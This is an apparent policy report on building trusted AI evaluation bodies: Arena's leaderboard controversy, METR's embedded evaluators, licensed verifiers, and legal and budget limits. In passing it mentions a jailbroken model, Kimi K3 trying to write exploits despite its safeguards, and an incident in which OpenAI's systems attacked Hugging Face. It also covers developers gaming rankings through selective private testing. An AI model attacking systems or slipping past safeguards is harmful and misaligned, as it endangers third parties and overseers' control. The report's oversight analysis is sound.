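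In April 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized the ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models Arena ranks. They found that Arena let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use that data to learn what voters like. In one experiment, training on it improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112%. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 models to users, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models.

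The company, then still called LMArena, replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer. It said that open models' true share of the votes was about 41%, and that the 112% gain was measured on a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI, not by its own users' votes. It also said that choosing the best of many private versions made little difference. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions, with 3,000 votes each, would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would fade as new votes arrived after release.

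A rough calculation supports the estimate of 11 points. Suppose that all 50 versions are equally good and that each plays 3,000 contests against an opponent of the same quality. Each should win half, with a standard error of

0.5 / √3,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

In an even contest, one point of score corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate, so the standard error is about 6.3 points. The luckiest of 50 results is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With Meta's 27 versions, the gain would be about 13 points. These gains are small, but models near the top of the ranking are often only a few points apart.

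The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good. The critics have the better case here, because developers make different versions expecting users to prefer some of them. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in April 2025 ranked second, but Meta had tuned it for conversation and did not release it. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd, a drop too large to be luck. The original ranking was accurate for the version tested, but the public couldn't get that version. Arena said Meta had misread its policy, and then tightened the rules.

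Allowing each developer one entry per released model would solve most of this problem. But Arena's customers are the developers, and private testing is a large part of what they want from it. The rating agencies also let the companies that paid them see provisional results before choosing which to use.

### The science panels

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. Britain started it after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023 and still provides its staff. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international bodies named people to its advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide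 what to say, so governments do not approve the text line by line as they do for the UN's climate panel.

That makes the report faster to produce and harder to weaken, but it also means no government has committed to its wording. The United States backed the first edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine. Bengio is one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, which gives sceptics an easy reason to discount a report about risk.

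In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a separate panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel must summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies, and its first summary was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

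The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, although two of its members are American. The United States objected to the UN having any role in AI, so better members or methods would not have won its vote. Two members are Chinese, and China supported the panel.

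### The seven features

The table checks each body against the seven features that give opposing sides reason to believe a scorekeeper. "Part" means the body partly has the feature, or has it only by habit.

| Body | Methods fixed in advance | Repeatable work | Money no party controls | Protected leaders | Duty to publish | Access by right | Record of errors | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
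| CAISI | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | No | Officials control its budget, its director and its reports |
| UK AISI | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | Part | One ministry runs it, and companies choose what it can test |
| METR | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | Donors pay, but companies set the terms of access |
| Epoch AI | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | Yes | Open data and published corrections, but some paid work for developers |
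| Artificial Analysis | Part | Part | No | Yes | No | No | No | Its customers include companies that it ranks |
| Arena | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | Developers pay it and can keep test scores private |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | No | No | It cites public research, but Britain pays for it |
| UN panel | Too new | Too new | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Too new | Members have fixed terms, and a resolution requires a yearly report |

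Epoch AI does best, largely because it studies things that outsiders can see. It would do worse if it had to test unreleased models, because it would then need the companies' permission, as METR does. The two government institutes score badly on independence but have staff, security clearances and access that Epoch AI lacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly criticizes the private side because safety claims still rely on tests run by the companies or by assessors they select.

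Every row of the table has the same entry in the access column. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had legal power to demand access to general-purpose models, but it is a regulator that can also fine the companies.

### Bodies that both sides cite

Opponents sometimes use the same source. Lutnick welcomed the Kimi K3 assessment as proof that America still leads. Three weeks later Ro Khanna, the Democrat who wrote to him about CAISI, cited it as a warning, because Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to write exploits. Both quoted the assessment correctly and neither disputed its numbers, but they disagreed about which finding mattered more. Budd, a Republican, had relied on CAISI's DeepSeek evaluations in much the same way.

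Both sides of the argument about how fast AI is moving cite METR. People who expect rapid change point to its time horizons. Sceptics often point to its 2025 experiment, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably speed programmers up, but the old result still circulates without that update.

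In the dispute over chip export controls, both Nvidia and Chris McGuire, who defends the controls, have used estimates from SemiAnalysis. Both Chinese and American developers advertise their Arena rankings. When Kimi K3 came out, commentators pointed to its Arena results, while Moonshot said the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*.

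These are all examples of settling by shared use, but people chose the findings that helped them and didn't have to mention the rest. Policymakers in Washington can ignore METR's findings, but a senator who dislikes a Congressional Budget Office score still has to deal with it before the bill can pass.

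## Designs for an AI scorekeeper and what each could settle

Politicians can ignore METR and Epoch AI because no law gives their numbers any force. The fifth premise of the case for an AI scorekeeper is that somebody can build a body with more standing than these groups and the access it needs. Legislators, think tanks and AI companies have proposed several designs, which differ mostly in who appoints the leaders, who pays, what the law lets the body inspect, and who can stop it from publishing.

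| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Access by law | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report on Chinese technology | The president, through the commerce secretary | The Commerce Department | The government's own records, but nothing in China | The secretary, or officials who classify a figure |
| Technology office in Congress | A board of six senators and six representatives | Congress, every year | Agencies' information, and subpoenas if the board votes for them | The board |
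| State verifier laws | A state agency in California; Illinois names no licensing body | Developers | An audit from 2028 in Illinois, nothing compulsory in California | Mostly the developer |
| Federal verifier bills | The Commerce Department | Probably developers | The most powerful models, twice a year | The department, which receives the reports |
| Clearinghouse | A federal body that assigns auditors | Companies that opt in | Whatever companies accept by joining | Not yet specified |
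| Evaluators inside companies | The company | Donors or the company | None | The company, by redacting |
| Science court | Both sides agree on the judges | A sponsoring agency | None | Nobody, once the judges have ruled |

### A yearly report on Chinese technology

Kakutani modelled the proposed "China Tech Power" report on the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. In November 2025, two House Republicans and a Democrat introduced a version that covers only AI. The *China AI Power Report Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the commerce secretary to report to two committees within 180 days and then annually for three more years. FDD Action (2025), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argued that the report would give Congress and the executive branch a shared understanding of where China stands.

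The bill lists 16 subjects, from chip factories to humanoid robots. The Commerce Department would have to estimate how many controlled chips have reached mainland China, by what routes, and what share of China's computing power they supply. It would also have to assess how much Chinese companies use rented chips abroad. Counts of chips by location leave out this use.

Most of this could stay secret, because the bill allows a classified annex. The unclassified part needs to cover only three subjects: how many AI chips China made last year, how many it will probably make next year, and how far Chinese AI technology has spread abroad. The annex could contain Commerce's estimate of smuggled chips and its assessment of whether the controls work. Commerce would not have to post even the unclassified part online.

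Commerce would also be judging its own export controls, and the bill tells it to recommend ways to strengthen them. People who think the controls are a mistake would have good reason to be suspicious of the rest of the report.

Congress already gets a yearly report on China from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which does not answer to the president. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on AI. But the commission's job is also to recommend policy. This year's report made 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), and anyone who dislikes them has a reason to doubt the report's figures.

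### Reopening the technology office

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1972 statute is still in force and lets the office's board subpoena documents by majority vote. The 12 members of Congress on the board are split evenly between the parties, so a subpoena would need at least one vote from each. With a majority, the office could demand Nvidia's sales records and use them to count chips. This would require no new law, though Nvidia could fight the demand in court.

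Under the statute, the office may publish its findings but does not have to, and the board can withhold confidential business information. Requiring publication would take an amendment.

The old office's long studies would also be too slow for AI. An AI scorekeeper would need people who can test a model in the week it comes out. A revived office would be as easy to close as the old one unless Congress needed its work. Each chamber could create that need by changing its own rules, for example by barring votes on chip export bills until the office has published an estimate of the chips involved. Similar rules protect the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

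### Licensed verifiers

Four American measures on verifiers, which check single products or companies, show how much the details can differ. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compared them:

- California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency certify verifiers by 2028. No developer has to hire one.
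- Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers.
- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses.
- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license the verifiers. It would also override some state AI laws.

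Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would also set the level of acceptable risk, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. This design would settle disputes by rule. Hadfield explained in the Washington Examiner that a verifier would not ban a product it found too dangerous to release, but a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

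Both federal bills would give the job of licensing verifiers to the department whose secretary ordered Fable 5 offline. CAISI would receive the verifiers' reports, but officials told it in June to pause its own reports. Unless publication is required, the public might never see private verifiers' work, even if it is excellent.

Even published verdicts would not produce a ranking of developers. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to one version of a system, in one setting, for stated uses. That is sensible for a safety certificate, but it means that two developers' certificates may not be comparable. They propose tiered access to the results. The company and the overseeing body would see the full report, the public would get a short statement in a fixed format, and policymakers would get anonymous results pooled across many evaluations. Pooled results could show that models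 in general are getting better at hacking, but not which company's model is best at it.

### Keeping the auditor's fee away from the auditor

If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, they can shop for a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies, and assign an auditor to each job. Senator Franken proposed a similar arrangement for credit ratings in 2010.

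The clearinghouse's weak point is that joining would be voluntary. A company that expected a bad audit could stay out, so the clearinghouse would mostly audit developers that expected to do well. Kalkar and colleagues would require the fees by law, set aside part of the fund for repeating disputed work, and let neither funders nor the original evaluators veto the repeat. They would also have an arbitrator make final decisions in disputes about access.

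There is a good precedent for funding a scorekeeper with money from opposing interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. In the 1990s industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles to early deaths, and complained that they could not see the data, which included confidential health records. The institute hired an outside team, gave it access to the records, and in 2000 reported that the original findings held up. Some critics remained unconvinced, but they could no longer credibly argue that nobody had checked the findings.

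### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. These evaluators see far more than any outside body has before, but only because the companies let them.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company said it could not make everything public itself because some details would help attackers and others, such as figures on compute, are commercially sensitive. Training compute is also one of the main things a scorekeeper would want to know.

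OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a non-profit lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides what they see. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

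Transluce said this was not employee-like access, but it may tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's terms are similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that staff need advance approval to talk to them freely. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers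 worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

So far the companies have let evaluators publish criticism, but not always the evidence for it. In May METR (2026) published its view that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI's review of a METR post the previous October had led to one material edit, the removal of a reference to an unpublished draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

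The dispute in November was harder to dismiss. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the figure was to 2. But readers still could not check the calculation, because the data behind it stayed private.

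Some critics think the arrangement can't work at all. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The ties probably matter less than Anthropic's ability to withdraw access, since METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite those ties. Goodfire is a clearer case of blurred roles, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company.

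### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, suggested a different approach in 1967. He thought governments kept getting contradictory advice from scientists who mixed facts with politics, and he wanted a hearing that would deal only with the facts. A White House advisory task force he chaired published a detailed plan for a "science court" in 1976.

An agency would pick a dispute, and each side would choose a manager for its case. Each manager would send the other a list of factual statements to accept or challenge one by one. The court would publish the statements that both sides accepted. The managers would then argue over the rest, with cross-examination, before a panel of judges. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the result and were acceptable to both sides. They would rule on the disputed statements but would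 not recommend policy.

No government ever held a science court. Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that facts and values in these disputes do not separate cleanly, and that whoever chose the question would shape the answer. The best chance came in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line, but the farmers and the power companies never agreed on what it should decide. Arthur Kantrowitz, who had proposed the idea, later ran small hearings on missile defence at Dartmouth College, but they had no official standing.

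The Fable dispute suggests a simpler reason. Anthropic would have gained a lot from a hearing on whether other models could do what the jailbroken Fable did. The administration had already switched the model off and would have had to reveal its evidence at a hearing. A side that can get its way without winning the argument has no reason to attend, and the 1976 plan could not compel it to.

The exchange of statements is still worth copying, because it needs no judges. Supporters and critics of the chip controls could each write 20 statements and publish the ones both sides accept. A scorekeeper could then spend its time on the rest.

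### What the law allows

American law makes it hard for one body to be both independent and powerful. In 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed dismissal only for specific causes. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which greatly weakened the protection of executive agency heads against being fired without cause. The Federation of American Scientists expects the decision to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. If Congress gave CAISI's director a fixed term, the president could probably end it early.

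A scorekeeper inside Congress avoids that problem but faces a constitutional limit. A 1985 law told the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, to calculate automatic spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), holding that an officer whom Congress can remove, such as the comptroller general, may not execute the laws. Congress gave the job to the White House budget office the next year.

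A technology office in Congress could publish a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking, but a law could not require Commerce to block the model because of that finding. Congress can still attach consequences to the finding in its own rules. A president can't fire private verifiers, but the president's appointees would decide which ones keep their licences.

Trade secrets limit what any of these bodies could publish. Federal employees commit a crime if they reveal a company's confidential business information without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises secrecy and then publishes. Statistics offices usually avoid this problem by publishing totals, but that works badly when one company dominates the total. For example, a figure for American sales of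 AI chips would come close to revealing Nvidia's. A statute would have to state in advance which figures the scorekeeper will publish.

Classified information is the harder limit. Congress's analysts can hold clearances and read intelligence estimates of Chinese chip stocks, but the executive branch decides what they may repeat. A president who disliked an estimate could keep it secret without firing anyone.

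### What it would cost

Money is a small part of the difficulty. CBO asked for $76.3 million for 2027 and has about 270 staff, or roughly $280,000 a person including rent and computers. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years. If a law required an audit of that size twice a year at six developers, the work would take 24 person-years and cost about $7 million at CBO's spending per person. AI specialists cost more, but even at triple that rate the total would be about $20 million, not counting computing power.

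That is roughly the $22 million the old technology office cost in 1995, which would be a little under $50 million today. Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year on its AI Security Institute, and CAISI gets $10 million to $15 million. The US-China commission spends only about $4 million, but it mostly reads and holds hearings.

Supervising an industry of auditors costs far more than doing a few audits. Kalkar and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a model. It inspects the firms that audit American companies, and its 2025 budget was about $400 million. Those companies fund it through a compulsory fee. A voluntary fund is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts. Meta could not take the money back, but the board still needs the company to top up the trust.

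### Five questions

**How good is an open-weight model?** Almost any of the designs could answer this, because the model is free to download. A technology office in Congress would have an advantage over CAISI because it would not answer to the commerce secretary. Two bodies with separate private tests would be better still. If both found a Chinese model six months behind, using the same definition of "behind", most informed people would probably believe them. People who prefer another definition would still be arguing from the same scores. This is the only one of the five questions that a scorekeeper could often settle simply by being believed.

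**How good is an unreleased model?** Only a mandatory verifier would have a legal right to test one. The embedded evaluators can examine unreleased models now, but Transluce's terms rule out publishing results on internal models, and OpenAI could decline to extend the pilot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release would not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A law that covers only released models would miss such a problem. If the law also covered models in development, the dispute could be settled by rule, with the verifier reporting and a court deciding. The public would mostly have to trust the verifier and the court, since a detailed account of a dangerous model could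 itself be dangerous.

**How many advanced chips does China have?** The best design combines two of the proposals. Commerce and the intelligence agencies hold the licences, customs records and secret estimates, so they would have to supply the data. The technology office could then check the methods and publish a range, much as CBO works from other agencies' records. *Bowsher* would not prevent this, because publishing an estimate does not execute a law. The range would stay wide, because none of these agencies could count chips inside Chinese data centres and smuggling leaves no public records. Both camps might still use it, with supporters of the controls quoting the top and critics the bottom. That would be better than quoting 25,000 and 660,000 from different sources with different definitions.

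**Have the export controls worked?** None of the designs could settle this, because the answer depends on what China would have done without the controls. Under the China AI bill, Commerce would issue a verdict, which is probably the least useful thing it could publish. An office in Congress could instead build a model with visible assumptions, such as how much faster DeepSeek would have moved with twice the chips, and let each side substitute its own. The science court's exchange of statements would also help. It might establish that both sides accept the chip count but disagree about whether Beijing would have spent as much on its own factories anyway. That would narrow the dispute, but Congress would still have to vote on the rest.

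**What will AI be able to do in three years?** In last year's defence bill, Congress created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to make long-range forecasts and recommend policy, Fox News reported. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to add China's progress towards artificial general intelligence to the Pentagon's report on the Chinese military. Nobody can verify a forecast for 2029 before then, but Congress could adopt one by rule, as it does when it measures bills against CBO's baseline. If every agency had to plan from the same published forecast, officials who thought it too low would have to argue publicly for a change. The forecaster should also publish predictions for the next six months, which people could check in time to decide how much to trust the longer-range ones.

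### Can the tests keep up?

Supporters of verifiers concede that measurement lags behind the technology. Hadfield argues for licensing private bodies on the grounds that the tests a verifier needs do not exist yet and that a market would pay people to invent them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

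An annual report is a poor way to publish the abilities of models because its figures can fall far behind. Suppose, as a round number, that the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, and that the report's data are six months old when it comes out. The true figure would be 2^(6/4), or 2.8 times the reported one, on the day of publication, and 2^(18/4), or about 23 times the reported one, just before the next edition. CAISI and the British institute posted their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and a scorekeeper would need to work at roughly that speed.

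Other numbers stay accurate longer. If American and Chinese models improve at the same rate, a six-month gap between them will still be six months next year. The number of chips in a country also changes more slowly than what a model can do with them.

Better timing does not help if the test is too easy. A scorekeeper can then publish a lower bound ("at least 20 hours") or report that it doesn't know. Kalkar and colleagues think "insufficient evidence" should be an acceptable result of an evaluation, so that a company cannot pass by withholding what the evaluator needs. The lag is most dangerous with licensed verifiers, because a pass has legal weight. Connecticut's pilot programme lets a verified company use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit, so a company could gain legal protection from a test that was already out of date when it passed.

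### When an official number is wrong

An official figure can also make people more certain than the evidence justifies. Kakutani cited the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 as an example of what an annual report could supply. If the China report had existed that year, it might well have published that number as the government's answer, although some outside estimates were about four times as high.

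Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" shows that even a true statement can hide uncertainty. Readers would treat any estimate above two as alarming, so a company with an estimate just under that had a reason to say it was below two without saying how close it was.

A scorekeeper can avoid much of this by always publishing a range, showing how the answer changes under other definitions, and including dissents. The American intelligence agencies' 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles, for example, included the Air Force's disagreement. Journalists will still quote the middle number, but opponents can cite the range in response.

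Ranges cause trouble when a law needs a yes or no. Suppose Congress voted to pay for more inspectors if smugglers had brought in over 500,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would release the money, but the low end of its range, 290,000, would not. Congress would have to write into the law which number counts. That choice depends on which mistake would be worse, so Congress should make it, not the scorekeeper.

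### The next Congress

Every bill that Congress has not passed expires when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of the China report and verifier bills will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact a bill.

The technology office has the easiest route because it needs money but no new law. Congress could put the money in the bill that funds its own operations. The president has to sign that bill, but presidents have traditionally left Congress's budget to Congress. Getting Republicans to join the board and use the office would be harder, since they closed it last time and would otherwise see it as a Democratic project.

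The China report has sponsors in both parties, and Congress could add it to the defence bill it passes every year. Its lead sponsor, James Moylan of Guam, tried to do so in June with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed the defence bill by only 216 to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and Congress had not enacted it by early August. The House also doesn't adopt every amendment offered. Democrats could use a new version to require publication of the smuggling estimate.

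Verifiers have the widest support but also raise the most points of dispute. The Great American AI Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would override some state laws, and states that have just passed their own may object. The administration has so far preferred a voluntary accord in which companies promise to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

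If Congress passes nothing, Illinois's audits will still begin in 2028. They would give outside auditors a legal footing that METR and Transluce lack today, at least with the companies the law covers.
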